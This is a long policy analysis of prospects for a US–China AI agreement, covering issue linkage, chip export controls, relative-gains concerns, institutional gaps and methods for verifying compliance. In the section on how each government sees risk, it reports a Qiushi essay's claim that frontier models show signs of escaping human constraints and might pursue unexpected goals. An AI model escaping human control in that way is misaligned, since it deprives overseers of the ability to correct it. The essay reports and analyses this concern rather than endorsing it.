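Tollison and Willett (1979), in *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, observed that in most well-known cases of issue linkage, a country seemed to be using its power in one area as leverage in others. They added mutual benefit as another motive, drawing on the economics of exchange. Countries rarely care about every issue equally, so both can gain if each concedes on issues it cares less about in return for concessions on those that matter more to it.

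Sebenius (1983), in *Negotiation arithmetic*, treated the list of issues as something negotiators choose. Adding an issue can create or widen the "zone of possible agreement" (the set of deals both sides prefer to no deal). It can also shrink or destroy that zone, or let the stronger side take more. Removing an issue can have any of these effects. Sebenius also warned that changing the agenda can cause unforeseen complications.

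### An example with invented numbers

The illustrative figures below show how much each government would gain or lose from an agreement compared with having none. Nobody has measured the real gains and losses. Each government accepts any deal that leaves it better off.

| Agreement | United States | China | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channel for reporting AI incidents | +2 | +2 | Both accept |
| Limits on releasing dangerous open-weight models | +4 | −2 | China refuses |
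| Looser American chip controls | −3 | +5 | United States refuses |
| All three together | +3 | +5 | Both accept |
| Inspection of model weights | +1 | −6 | China refuses |
| All four together | +4 | −1 | China refuses |

If the governments negotiate one item at a time, they get only the incident channel. China won't limit its open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and the United States won't loosen its chip controls. Each concession would help the other side more than it would hurt the side making it. If the governments negotiate the channel and both concessions as one package, all three pass, and both countries do better than they would from the channel alone.

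Adding inspections pushes China's total below zero, so China rejects the whole package, including the channel that both governments wanted. The United States could offer further concessions to get China to accept. But inspections lower China's total by 6 and raise the United States' total by only 1, so both would usually do better to drop them.

Whether a clause leads a country to reject a package depends on what else the package contains. If looser chip controls were worth 7 to China instead of 5, China would gain 1 from the full package of four items and would accept it.

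The governments could also combine the two approaches. Release limits and chip controls are an acceptable deal by themselves, worth +1 to the United States and +3 to China. The two sides could therefore set up the channel separately and bundle the other two items, which would give the same totals without putting the channel at risk.

The main reason to hold the channel back would be leverage. Washington could refuse to open it unless China limited its models. Together, those two items are worth 6 to the United States and nothing to China, and Tollison and Willett saw this use of power in most real cases. The threat is weak because Washington would lose 2 by carrying it out, and Beijing knows that.

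Real negotiators don't have such a table, because neither side knows how much the other values each item, and each has a reason to exaggerate how much a concession would hurt it. The value of one item can also depend on which others are in the deal. A promise is worth less to the United States if it can't tell whether China is keeping it, so leaving out inspections might lower the value of other items. Inspections matter less for a limit on releases, which are public, than for a limit on what companies train in private.

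A government also contains more than one player. Musgrave (2010), in *Entangling Alliances*, models a president who proposes deals that either Congress or a foreign government can veto. When two issues are negotiated separately, Congress blocks any change on one and the foreign government blocks any change on the other. A president who combines them can sometimes get both through, because each opponent's gain on one issue makes up for its loss on the other.

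Musgrave's main case is Richard Nixon's dispute with Japan over textiles. Between 1969 and 1972, Nixon got Japan to restrict its textile exports by linking the issue to the return of Okinawa, which the United States still occupied. Taiwan's exports threatened the same American industry, and Washington had similar leverage over Taiwan, but Nixon refused to link trade and security there. Musgrave concludes that a president's power to resist linkage may matter more than the power to force it.

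The wider evidence on whether linkage works is mixed. Among the studies that Musgrave reviews, one found that linkage sped up the opening of agricultural trade, while another found little evidence that creditors get debts repaid by threatening to restrict trade. In *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations*, Carraro and Marchiori (2004) note that even the pioneers of the theory stressed the extra transaction costs of negotiating issues together.

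### Chip controls as something to trade

For Washington, chip controls are the obvious concession to offer. They are also a moving target, because the United States has just tightened them.

The Straits Times reported that Bessent said on 20 November that the H200, Nvidia's second-tier AI chip, was still the most advanced chip China could buy with a license. But Chinese companies could get around the limits by renting computing power in data centers abroad. The Commerce Department's rule of 16 November is meant to prevent this.

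The rule requires a supplier to get a license before sending advanced chips to any data center in the world if it knows the center will give Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts the limit at roughly the power of 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. Data centers that already provided that much to Chinese companies have 90 days to get a license. The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where American officials see a high risk of diversion to China. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds the United Arab Emirates to the list. Exceptions include one for certain American companies in the first five countries.

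The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. It also formally abolished the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that Trump officials had already said they would not enforce.

In one way, the new rule might make chip controls easier to bargain with. The United States can't take back a chip once Nvidia has shipped it to China, but it could let Chinese companies rent computing power abroad and stop them later if Beijing broke a deal. The Commerce Department decides on licenses case by case, so it could open access in stages.

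US domestic politics, however, gives Beijing reason to doubt that a concession on chips would last, so it may give little in return for one. Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in the Biden White House, attributed the rule to the controversy over Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive and the industry's most prominent opponent of chip controls. Huang resigned in November and returned to the job on 23 November. The House of Representatives had already passed a bill on remote access in January. William Yang of the International Crisis Group expects Democrats to press for stricter controls when the new Congress takes office, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

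### The case for leaving chips out

MacCarthy and Schonander want AI safety talks to leave export controls alone. They reject the trade in the example, in which the United States allows China more powerful chips and China restrains its open-weight models. They argue that the two subjects are independent, so an American politician can favor tougher chip controls and still support talks on common dangers. A bargain over chips would force such politicians to choose between the controls and the talks.

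They also worry that Beijing would see pressure to restrict open models as an attempt to hold back Chinese industry, with safety as a pretext, because Chinese companies rely on these models to spread their technology at home and abroad. The United States places no restrictions on its own open models, which would make the demand harder to defend.

Chris McGuire, the former Biden administration official, reaches the same conclusion from a more hawkish position. He wants stricter export controls to preserve the largest possible American lead. MacCarthy and Schonander quote him as saying that even escalating the controls would not "preclude co-operation with China on AI safety", and he wants the dialogue to focus on safety.

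Insulation suits MacCarthy and Schonander's proposal better than McGuire's. They propose an exchange of methods that requires no concessions, so it can proceed without a trade. McGuire, however, wants China to accept limits on its AI development. In the example, that is close to asking China to accept the −2 without the +5. China might still agree if it feared the danger enough, but excluding chips from the negotiations removes the most obvious thing the US could offer in return.

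China has been unwilling to keep the subjects separate, as at Geneva in 2024. MacCarthy and Schonander blame mismatched delegations there, with American technical experts facing Chinese political and foreign policy officials. Better matched teams might help, but if Chinese officials raised the chip controls because those controls were hurting Chinese companies, different officials would probably have raised them too.

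In 2026, the same agencies are involved in both the AI talks and the chip dispute, which makes the two even harder to separate. The Treasury secretary leads the American side of the AI dialogue, and the Treasury directed the work on the November chip rule together with the National Security Council. China's commerce ministry, which announces the AI talks, accused Washington of departing from the two presidents' "important consensus" with the rule, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted. The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* suggested that the dispute might also affect the AI dialogue.

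The Cairo Review's 2025 essay *A Costly Illusion of Control* goes further and argues that American policy toward Chinese AI, centered on export controls, has blocked any international system of AI safety. It argues that no set of safeguards can work worldwide without China, and that Washington is trying to contain the country whose help it needs. "Blocked" is too strong for small steps, since the two governments agreed on the incident channel and the dialogue while the controls were in force. Those agreements don't settle whether China would join a more demanding system with the controls still in place.

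### Throttling in exchange for pacing

*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Simon Goldstein, 2026) proposes using the connection that MacCarthy and Schonander want to cut. The article followed calls by the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to slow frontier AI, and it concerns pacing, or agreed limits on how fast frontier AI advances. Salib and Goldstein expect China to reject any pacing deal that would leave it permanently in second place, and they conclude that the United States must be prepared to threaten "throttling" to get a deal that binds both sides.

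A threat of this kind makes refusal worse for China without making the package any better. Suppose that, in the example, rejecting the four-part package would bring new American restrictions that leave China worse off by 3. Accepting the package would leave China worse off by only 1, so it would now accept, even with inspections included.

The most obvious way for the United States to throttle China's AI is to restrict its supply of chips, but the November rule tightened those controls without Washington publicly asking for pacing in return. If Chinese leaders believe that the United States will keep adding restrictions whatever they do, they have no reason to concede anything. To make Salib's bargain credible, Washington would have to state what it wanted and be willing to hold back, or even lift, controls that many in Congress support regardless of their value in a bargain.

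China can make threats too. It produces 99% of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in semiconductors, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). In December 2024 it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in retaliation for chip restrictions, and its export controls helped make Washington back down in the trade war of 2025. The ban is on hold until 27 January 2027, but VOA quotes Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund as saying that China has kept its general licensing requirements and a prohibition on exports for American military use. If China responded to throttling by resuming the ban, the United States would be hurt too.

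American leverage may also shrink with time. Bessent said that Chinese companies were ordering few H200s while they tried to develop their own chips, though he thought they were probably many years behind. A pacing deal that depended on the threat of throttling could weaken as China caught up, unless the deal had by then given Beijing other reasons to stay.

### Whether talks can survive a quarrel

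Leaving chips off the agenda doesn't protect a narrow agreement if either government can suspend it over something else. On 5 August 2022, two days after Nancy Pelosi left Taiwan, China's foreign ministry announced eight measures in response to her visit. China halted the maritime and climate talks, cancelled talks between military commanders and between defense policy officials, and suspended cooperation on illegal drugs, transnational crime, legal assistance and the return of illegal migrants.

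Apart from the military ones, these subjects had little to do with Taiwan. Washington wanted Chinese help on several of them, which may be why Beijing chose them. A country gains the most leverage from suspending an arrangement when the other side needs it more. The incident channel in the example is worth 2 to each country, so suspending it would hurt China as much as the United States. China would be more likely to suspend a channel that mainly reassured Americans.

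The interruptions ended at different times. Climate talks resumed after Biden and Xi met in Bali in November 2022. Military contacts and cooperation on drugs did not resume until the presidents met at Woodside a year later, and the maritime meetings resumed later still. In each case, officials could resume this work only after the leaders had repaired the relationship.

By contrast, the quarrel over chips in November 2026 did not stop cooperation on several other issues. China threatened to retaliate on the 17th but still received Trump in Shenzhen on the 18th, and its account of their meeting the next day included a promise of more cooperation on AI and drug controls. On the 24th China extended the pause in its minerals ban. The maritime and farm trade meetings went ahead, but it is still unclear whether the AI dialogue did.

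One explanation is that Beijing treats Taiwan differently from commerce. It responded to Pelosi's visit by cutting contacts across the board, but has responded to chip controls mostly with threats and trade restrictions. On this view, AI talks could survive much economic conflict but not a crisis over Taiwan.

The two governments may also have wanted calm in November. The Straits Times reports in *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026) that Xi wants steady relations before a Communist Party leadership congress in 2027 and is waiting to see how strictly Washington enforces the chip rule. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, thinks Chinese officials attribute the new restrictions to divisions within the Trump administration, which gives them a reason to protect their relationship with the president. If so, the talks survived because both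 leaders chose not to link them to the dispute, and either could change his mind. Nixon made a similar choice when he didn't link Taiwan's textiles to its security.

The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. If it lapses and the AI dialogue continues, that would be much better evidence of insulation from trade disputes than a week when both presidents were trying to get along.

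## What stands in the way of any agreement

Even if disputes over trade and Taiwan don't end the talks on AI, other obstacles to agreement remain. Some mainly hinder a broad treaty, while others could prevent even a small deal.

### Who gains more

In the example with invented numbers, each government accepted any deal that left it better off. The political scientist Joseph Grieco argued in 1988 that states are often pickier than this. A state may refuse a deal that benefits it if its rival benefits more, because the rival could later use its new strength against it. Grieco expressed the value of a deal to a state as:

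U = V − k(W − V)

Here V is the state's own gain, W is its partner's gain, and k is how much the state minds a gap between the two gains. If k is zero, the state cares only about its own gain.

In the example, the incident channel is worth 2 to each country, so there is no gap and both accept it whatever k is. Trading looser chip controls for limits on open-weight models is worth 1 to the United States and 3 to China. Washington therefore values the trade at 1 − 2k and refuses it if k is more than 0.5. The package of all three items is worth 3 − 2k to Washington, which stays positive until k reaches 1.5. If k is 1, Washington would prefer the channel alone (worth 2) and would accept the package (worth 1) only if Beijing refused to open the channel otherwise.

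Concern about relative gains favors narrow deals with even benefits over lopsided ones. Negotiators can sometimes balance a lopsided deal by adding a clause that favors the side that gains less, which is an argument for packages. Grieco expected states to seek terms that roughly preserved the existing balance of power between them.

Trump has talked as if the United States has a high k. On 26 September he told reporters, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other", according to CBS News. He put the American lead at between one and two years and said that China wanted to stop American progress. Chinese officials have expressed the follower's side less bluntly. At the White House two days earlier, Xi had said that competition should be "a race of catching up with one another", not a contest that one side wins, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges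 ‘human control’ over AI* (2026). That month, China's commerce ministry accused the United States of seeking a "monopoly of the AI industry", according to AP's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

In one of two replies to Grieco published in 1991, Duncan Snidal showed that relative gains matter less as the number of states grows, because a state that turns down good deals falls behind others that accept them. His argument is weakest when there are only two rivals, and AI has two leading powers. Having only two powers makes a deal harder to accept, though it also makes the deal easier to police because, as Keohane and Victor point out, a few players can watch one another more easily.

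Robert Powell's reply is more useful. He argued that states care about relative gains when a rival could turn an advantage into a successful attack, not as ends in themselves. They care much less when a war would lose them more than they could gain. The question for AI is therefore what a lead would allow a country to do.

According to *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* (Werbach, 2025), the Biden administration saw AI as a race the United States could lead without necessarily winning, whereas the Trump administration thinks someone can win it. In September Trump said that "whoever wins AI, wins". OpenAI and Anthropic already use their best models to help train the next ones, and some researchers think that the first company to do this well could gain a permanent lead. If they are right, Powell's condition may well hold, and even a small difference in how much each country gains could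 prevent a deal on frontier development.

A deal on the pace of AI development shows how hard this problem is to avoid. Suppose the United States is 18 months ahead, in the middle of Trump's range, and both countries advance at the same speed. If they agree to go half as fast, China will need three years instead of 18 months to reach today's American level, so Beijing has reason to refuse. Washington has reason to reject a deal that bars both countries from going beyond that level, because the United States would have to stop at once while China caught up in 18 months. Any compromise would also require them to agree on the size of the lead.

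A narrow treaty on pacing would face this problem as much as a comprehensive one. Whether an agreement affects the lead matters more than how many issues it covers. An incident channel would barely affect it. A ban on using AI to find unknown flaws in software would affect it, because both governments want such tools for their own spies and soldiers, though they fear them in hostile hands. Werbach expects neither country to give them up.

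### Mistrust of motives

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI companies to slow down. He wrote that a worldwide slowdown would require cooperation with China. He also warned that a Chinese lead would pose a "grave danger" and urged Washington to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips.

Chinese state media had long suspected that talk of safety was a cover for containment, and the essay presented the two together. AP reported that Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Another editorial, Global Times' *China-US collaboration in AI not an option but an imperative*, accused people in Washington of using AI risk as a pretext for tighter chip controls, and leading American companies of using it to keep competitors out. On the Monday after the essay appeared, the foreign ministry's Guo Jiakun responded to calls for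 a slowdown by criticizing "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition", according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026).

Amodei does not speak for the US government, and the day before Guo spoke, Trump had played down the call for a slowdown. But Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society told AP that the obvious question for Beijing is what cooperation would consist of if the United States wants China's help with safety while denying it computing power.

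American critics suspect that China wants talks mainly for show. A contributor to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* summarizes their view that Beijing has long dissembled in arms control and military talks, and will use AI talks as "performative cover" for complaints about export controls. The contributor grants that this may be true but, like Seth Center, thinks that China now takes the risks more seriously. Complaining about export controls isn't proof of bad faith, since governments usually bring their main grievances to a negotiation.

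The most specific accusation concerns distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Developers routinely do this with their own models. The American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of doing it to American models without permission in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies said the six firms had extracted billions of tokens (the chunks of text that models process) since at least late 2024. The firms reportedly bought premium subscriptions in bulk, shared them among developers and sent requests through a gray market of proxies to hide their origin. China's commerce ministry called the claims groundless and said that many AI companies use distillation.

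The agencies added that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns. Even if it did not direct them, its likely awareness is enough to make Americans wary of sharing anything about how their models work. Before the September summit, Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, named distillation as one of the issues blocking cooperation.

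The accusation damages the trust that a joint agreement would need, but it also weakens one argument against American restraint, namely that China would race ahead if American companies slowed down. The agencies describe distillation as the core of the Chinese companies' development strategy. If they are right, slower progress at the American frontier would leave those companies with less to copy and slow them down too.

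Suspicion also affects technical exchanges. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) notes that Chinese researchers want access to the models they are supposed to assess, which is a reasonable scientific request. In Washington, it can look like an attempt to get hold of American technology. When American labs let their own government test their models, Beijing sees further evidence that the labs belong to the national security state.

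Mistrust is a bigger obstacle to a broad treaty, because each government would have to rely on the other in many areas at once and compliance would be harder to check. Narrow deals differ in how much trust they need. The Lima statement on nuclear weapons required little faith in the other side's motives. Sharing methods for testing models requires more, even though it looks like a modest technical step.

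### How each government sees the risk

The two governments also disagree about what they are trying to prevent, and the American position has changed quickly. On 24 September, before meeting Xi, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that "our guardrail is the DOJ" (the Justice Department). Eight weeks later, after Shenzhen, he said that superintelligence "may be too super" and announced the joint guardrails with Xi. The American public radio network NPR reported that US technology outages had by then led Trump to replace the White House's cyber director, and that midterm voters in both parties had opposed unlimited data center growth.

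At the same briefing, Trump said he would keep pushing for new data centers in the United States. His view of the danger has changed more clearly than his policy. He reversed his position in two months and could do so again, so Beijing has reason to want any promise in writing.

Trump also claimed in September that leaving AI alone was China's position. He was partly right, since China had not asked anyone to slow down and Guo had just dismissed such calls. But on the day of Guo's remarks about fear-mongering, Chinese authorities released the third version of their AI Safety Governance Framework, which classifies AI risks and recommends safeguards. The next day Guo called for stronger safeguards to keep AI from "getting out of control", according to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026). Chinese officials therefore recognize the risk of losing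 control of AI but do not see slowing down as the answer.

Chinese warnings about the danger became stronger in November. On the 16th, three days before the presidents met, the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published Qing Yuan's *How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance* (2026). Qing wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect and could even threaten human survival.

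According to *Trump on superintelligence*, a LessWrong post by jacquesthibs (2026), Matt Sheehan considers the essay's language on existential risk the strongest to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The post cautions that readers may take the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. It adds that the essay does not call for slower development, and that the Chinese phrase for "intelligence explosion" can mean a looser "burst" of intelligence.

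Qing's warning about human survival takes up one sentence in a long essay that also covers deepfakes, military escalation and attacks on power and water systems. Much of the essay is about unequal access to AI. Qing cites World Bank figures showing that a few developed countries have 87% of large models and 91% of the industry's venture capital. Beijing sees poorer countries' lack of access to AI as a failure of governance in itself, whereas Washington's main stated worry is that powerful models will reach the wrong people.

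Qing also advises governments to start with easy subjects and build trust through practical projects, since full consensus is out of reach for now. This resembles the case for narrow agreements, but the two sides could accept it and still disagree about which subjects are easy. Qing's examples are climate warnings, public health monitoring, disaster relief and applications that improve daily life. None of these is among the subjects that American officials have proposed for the bilateral talks, which include incident alerts and the testing of advanced models. Qing lists joint risk assessment and control of military AI among the areas where mistrust has made cooperation hard.

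*The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), is more hopeful, finding that the major powers are beginning to agree on the most catastrophic dangers. Official statements since July support this finding, but they provide much less evidence that the powers agree on remedies.

This obstacle is greatest for a comprehensive treaty, which would require countries to agree on what AI development threatens and what each country owes the others. A narrow deal can leave most of that unsettled. For example, the United States and China could use the same incident channel even if the United States wanted it because it fears criminals and China wanted it because it fears American cyberattacks.

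### Expertise without authority

Even if both governments wanted the same agreement, they would need officials who could carry it out. The Asia Society's June 2026 survey describes what it calls an "expertise-authority gap" in government agencies in Washington and Beijing.

| Function | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Testing frontier models | CAISI, in the Commerce Department: tests models by voluntary agreement, can't block a release | CnAISDA: a network of institutes, some of which test models; no regulatory power |
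| Testing for nuclear risks | The Energy Department's nuclear security agency: has run classified tests since April 2024 | No clear counterpart |
| Cyber defense and intelligence | NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office: strong on security, not built to judge AI models generally | Ministries of State Security and Public Security: strong on enforcement and intelligence |
| Regulating AI services | No single regulator | Cyberspace Administration: clears public AI services, with a focus on information control |
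| Industry and planning | Commerce Department, which also runs export controls | National Development and Reform Commission and the industry ministry |
| Diplomacy | State Department, including its arms control bureau | Foreign ministry: can't direct the domestic agencies |
| Leading the 2026 talks | Treasury: close to the president, few staff for AI | Vice-premier He Lifeng: in charge of finance and trade talks |

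CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, is also politically weak. In April 2026 the White House removed its new head, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked at Anthropic. In June, officials reportedly told the center to temporarily stop publishing its evaluations. An executive order that month asked companies to give the government up to 30 days' access to the most capable models before release, but participation is voluntary and the tests mainly cover cyberattacks.

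Several senior Chinese leaders share power over AI. Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, has a role in the party commission above the internet regulator, while Vice-premier Ding Xuexiang oversees science and technology. The military has its own channel. The Asia Society considers this fragmentation deliberate and warns that the officials who negotiate with Washington may not control the institutions that matter most. He Lifeng, for example, oversees trade and finance, so he would need other leaders' cooperation to commit China's security services or AI laboratories to anything.

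The two sides' institutions do not match. An American agency would have to work with a Chinese network that has no official power. One of the network's strongest members, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is on an American trade blacklist.

The Asia Society uses this diagnosis to explain why the Geneva talks of May 2024 produced no results. A National Security Council official and the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology led the American delegation. The Chinese foreign ministry sent its department for North America and Oceania rather than its arms control department. MacCarthy and Schonander blame the mismatch between the delegations, but the Asia Society thinks both were weak, because neither came from an institution that had technical knowledge of frontier models and authority over them.

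These accounts fit together if American experts attended but had no power to commit their government. But neither explains everything. The Asia Society says the channel did not survive the change of administration mainly because of who staffed it, yet no second round took place in the eight months Biden remained in office after Geneva. The dispute over chip controls probably also mattered. Biden and Xi were still able to reach the Lima understanding on nuclear weapons during those months, despite the same weak institutions, because it didn't require anyone to test a model.

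The gap is therefore a bigger problem for broad agreements, since each new subject involves more of the offices in the table. A treaty on AI development as a whole would involve nearly all of them. But a narrow agreement on model testing would also face the problem, because the gap between expertise and authority is widest in testing. Governments often create the offices they need only after a new technology forces them to. The Asia Society hopes that the dialogue itself will push both governments to create stronger institutions.

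### What the companies know

Better institutions would still depend on information that belongs to companies. Chatham House judges that regulators mostly lack the computing power to test frontier models independently and the legal authority to make companies disclose their results, so they rely on what developers choose to tell them.

This could undermine the incident channel, because a government can't warn another about an incident it hasn't heard of. In *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, an October 2026 commentary for Project Syndicate, Lee and Hedlin argue that both countries need to fix their own reporting systems before the channel can work.

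No American federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. Some states have reporting laws, but two federal bills, the AI Incident Reporting Act and the FRONTIER Act, have stalled in Congress. The White House's accord on superintelligence with the leading labs commits them to find and fix safety problems, but it doesn't require them to notify regulators and sets no deadlines for reports. Lee and Hedlin say the accord seems to leave most safety testing to the labs. The administration's Super Intelligence Force is designing a reporting system, but the Force isn't a regulator, so someone else would have to make its recommendations binding.

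CAISI, which the administration has renamed CAISSI to include "superintelligence", is also short of money. Lee and Hedlin put its annual budget at $15 million. Britain's AI Security Institute has nearly $90 million, about six times as much, although American developers released 59 notable models in 2025 and British developers released one. Those counts slightly exaggerate the difference in workload, because the British institute also tests American models, but most of the work is still in the United States.

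China's government has more legal power over its companies than the US government has over American ones. Its internet regulator recently required safety tests, ways to trace models and protection against loss of control. Officials from the regulator and the planning commission have visited Chinese labs to discuss restricting the release of the most advanced models. But China has no central body for AI safety, and many of its best technical experts work at research institutes that can't demand access to a company's models or inspect its internal records. Lee and Hedlin therefore recommend mandatory testing and independent auditors for the United States, and recommend that China connect its experts to the agencies that already have power.

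Unlike the other obstacles, this one affects a narrow deal at least as much as a broad treaty. A general promise of human control doesn't depend on companies reporting anything, but an incident channel is useless without reports. A comprehensive treaty would need the same information and much more, but Congress would probably have to pass a law to carry it out, and that law could require companies to report.

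The channel might even make companies less forthcoming. An American lab that discovers a dangerous weakness in its own model may hesitate to tell Washington if the report could end up in Beijing, especially while the FBI is accusing Chinese firms of copying American models. Companies would have more reason to cooperate if the law required reports and limited which details the government could pass on.

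## Checking compliance, and how a rule's scope changes the task

Even a government that knows what its own companies are doing has to convince the other government that they are complying. How hard a rule is to check depends less on how many issues it covers than on what an inspector would have to see to know that someone had broken it. Some narrow rules are easier to check than broad ones because an inspector has less to look at, though people often assume this of narrow agreements in general.

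Two surveys describe how states might check compliance with an AI agreement. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how the American and Chinese governments could each confirm that the other was keeping a bilateral deal. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) covers similar ground in more technical detail. Both assume that the cheating party is a well-funded state, and the second covers only activities that use thousands of AI chips for months.

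In their scheme, each country first declares its large clusters of AI chips and what it runs on them. An inspector then has to establish four things:

1. The chips really did the declared work.
2. That work complied with the rule.
3. The declared chips did no other large job.
4. The country has no large clusters that it failed to declare.

A cheat will choose whichever check is easiest to get past. If inspectors would catch 90% of violations of the first three kinds but only 20% of hidden clusters, a careful cheat would build a hidden cluster, and the system would have about a 20% chance of catching it. The last two checks are especially hard because they require proof that something does not exist.

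### The main methods

| Method | What it can detect | How a state could evade it | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip tracking | Chips that go missing between the factory and a declared site | Smuggling, front companies, chips bought before tracking began | Feasible now for new chips, if manufacturers cooperate |
| Data center inspection | Missing or extra chips at known sites | Undeclared sites, hidden rooms | Ready now, given access |
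| Security features inside chips | Which code and data a chip ran | Hacking the chip, or building in a flaw | Needs years of work and perhaps new chips |
| Network taps and power sensors | Work that doesn't match the declarations | Faked records, jobs small enough to pass as measurement error | Needs years of work, but could fit existing chips |
| Satellite images and power records | Large undeclared sites | Small, scattered or disguised sites | In use now |
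| Interviews, whistleblowers and spying | Any violation that enough people know about | A small, loyal and closely watched team | Ready now, but of unknown reliability |

Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for secret data centers, because so few companies can make advanced chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all advanced logic chips, three firms make the memory those chips need, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines. China's chip factories would also have to admit inspectors.

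Chips already sold are harder to find. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the others, which would leave about a million unaccounted for.

American export controls show how slow tracking can be. In 2024, US officials began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Nvidia did not put it on a no-sell list until June 2025, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). The United States has legal power over Nvidia but would have none over a Chinese chipmaker.

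At a known site, inspectors can count the chips and install cameras. A chip could also report its location by answering signals from servers around the world, since the delay in each reply limits how far the chip can be from that server. But anyone who extracted the chip's secret digital key could fake its location.

Finding a chip doesn't reveal what it is doing. In principle, chips could keep signed records of the code and data they run, but chip security has a poor history. Baker and his co-authors recount that in 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module. Manufacturers usually can't fix such flaws in existing chips, and replacing four million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

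Separate devices avoid some of this trouble. Taps on the cables between chips could record samples of the traffic, and meters could measure the power the chips use. Inspectors would re-run random pieces of the declared work on computers they trust, compare the results, and then check whether the declared jobs account for all the computing time. The strongest taps would require manufacturers to redesign equipment close to the chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a simpler approach, recording traffic only where a data center connects to the outside world, but leaves the detection of hidden clusters to other methods.

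Scher and Thiergart also suggest limiting what the chips can do. Inspectors could divide a data center into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The chips could still run models for users, but they could not exchange data fast enough to train a large model. Inspectors would only have to check the wiring and would not need to see any code.

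The simplest methods of checking compliance rely on people. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 listed 287 contributors, and Google's paper on Gemini listed 1,254, any of whom might have revealed a violation. A state could use a smaller, more loyal team, and automation will reduce the number of people it needs.

The security features inside chips, and the taps and sensors around them, still need years of research. Scher and Thiergart are hopeful anyway, because physical access can often replace missing technology. For example, if inspectors are allowed to enter a building and count the chips, the chips don't need to report their own location.

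### Four rules compared

The rules below are all possible subjects for a US–China agreement. Only the last would limit AI development generally.

| Rule | What an inspector would have to observe | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| A human takes part in every major strike decision | Who or what approved each strike, and whether that person had a real chance to refuse | Almost nothing |
| Each side reports serious AI incidents | Incidents that the other side kept quiet | Incidents that affect outsiders |
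| Companies test models before release | That the tests took place, on the same model the company later released | The release |
| No training run exceeds a set amount of computing | All large groups of chips, and what they are running | Chips, buildings, cooling equipment and power use |

The first rule is very narrow and nearly impossible to check. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. A weapon that waits for an officer's approval may be physically identical to one that doesn't, because the difference can be a software setting. A demonstration would show only how the weapon worked that day. Even if an officer approved every strike, an inspector would need to know whether the officer had considered the target or had just accepted the machine's suggestion within seconds.

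The methods in the table of techniques would hardly help, since a targeting system may need only a few chips. According to *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, detailed rules on mobile AI devices such as weapons would face severe political obstacles. No military is likely to let a rival's inspectors into its command posts during a war, which is when it would be most tempted to remove the human to act faster. Neither government could prove that it had kept a promise of human control, but the promise may still be worth making if both want that control anyway.

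Incident reporting is a little easier to check. If an AI agent from one country breaks into a power company in the other, the victim may have its own evidence and can see whether a warning arrived. But an incident inside a laboratory may leave no trace outside it, so silence could mean that nothing happened, that nobody noticed, or that the government hid it. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that self-reporting does not replace outside oversight. The reporting channel was still not operating in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), so it has no record to judge yet. Still, when one side fails to report an incident, the other usually loses a warning rather than a military advantage, so a reporting channel can be useful without strict verification.

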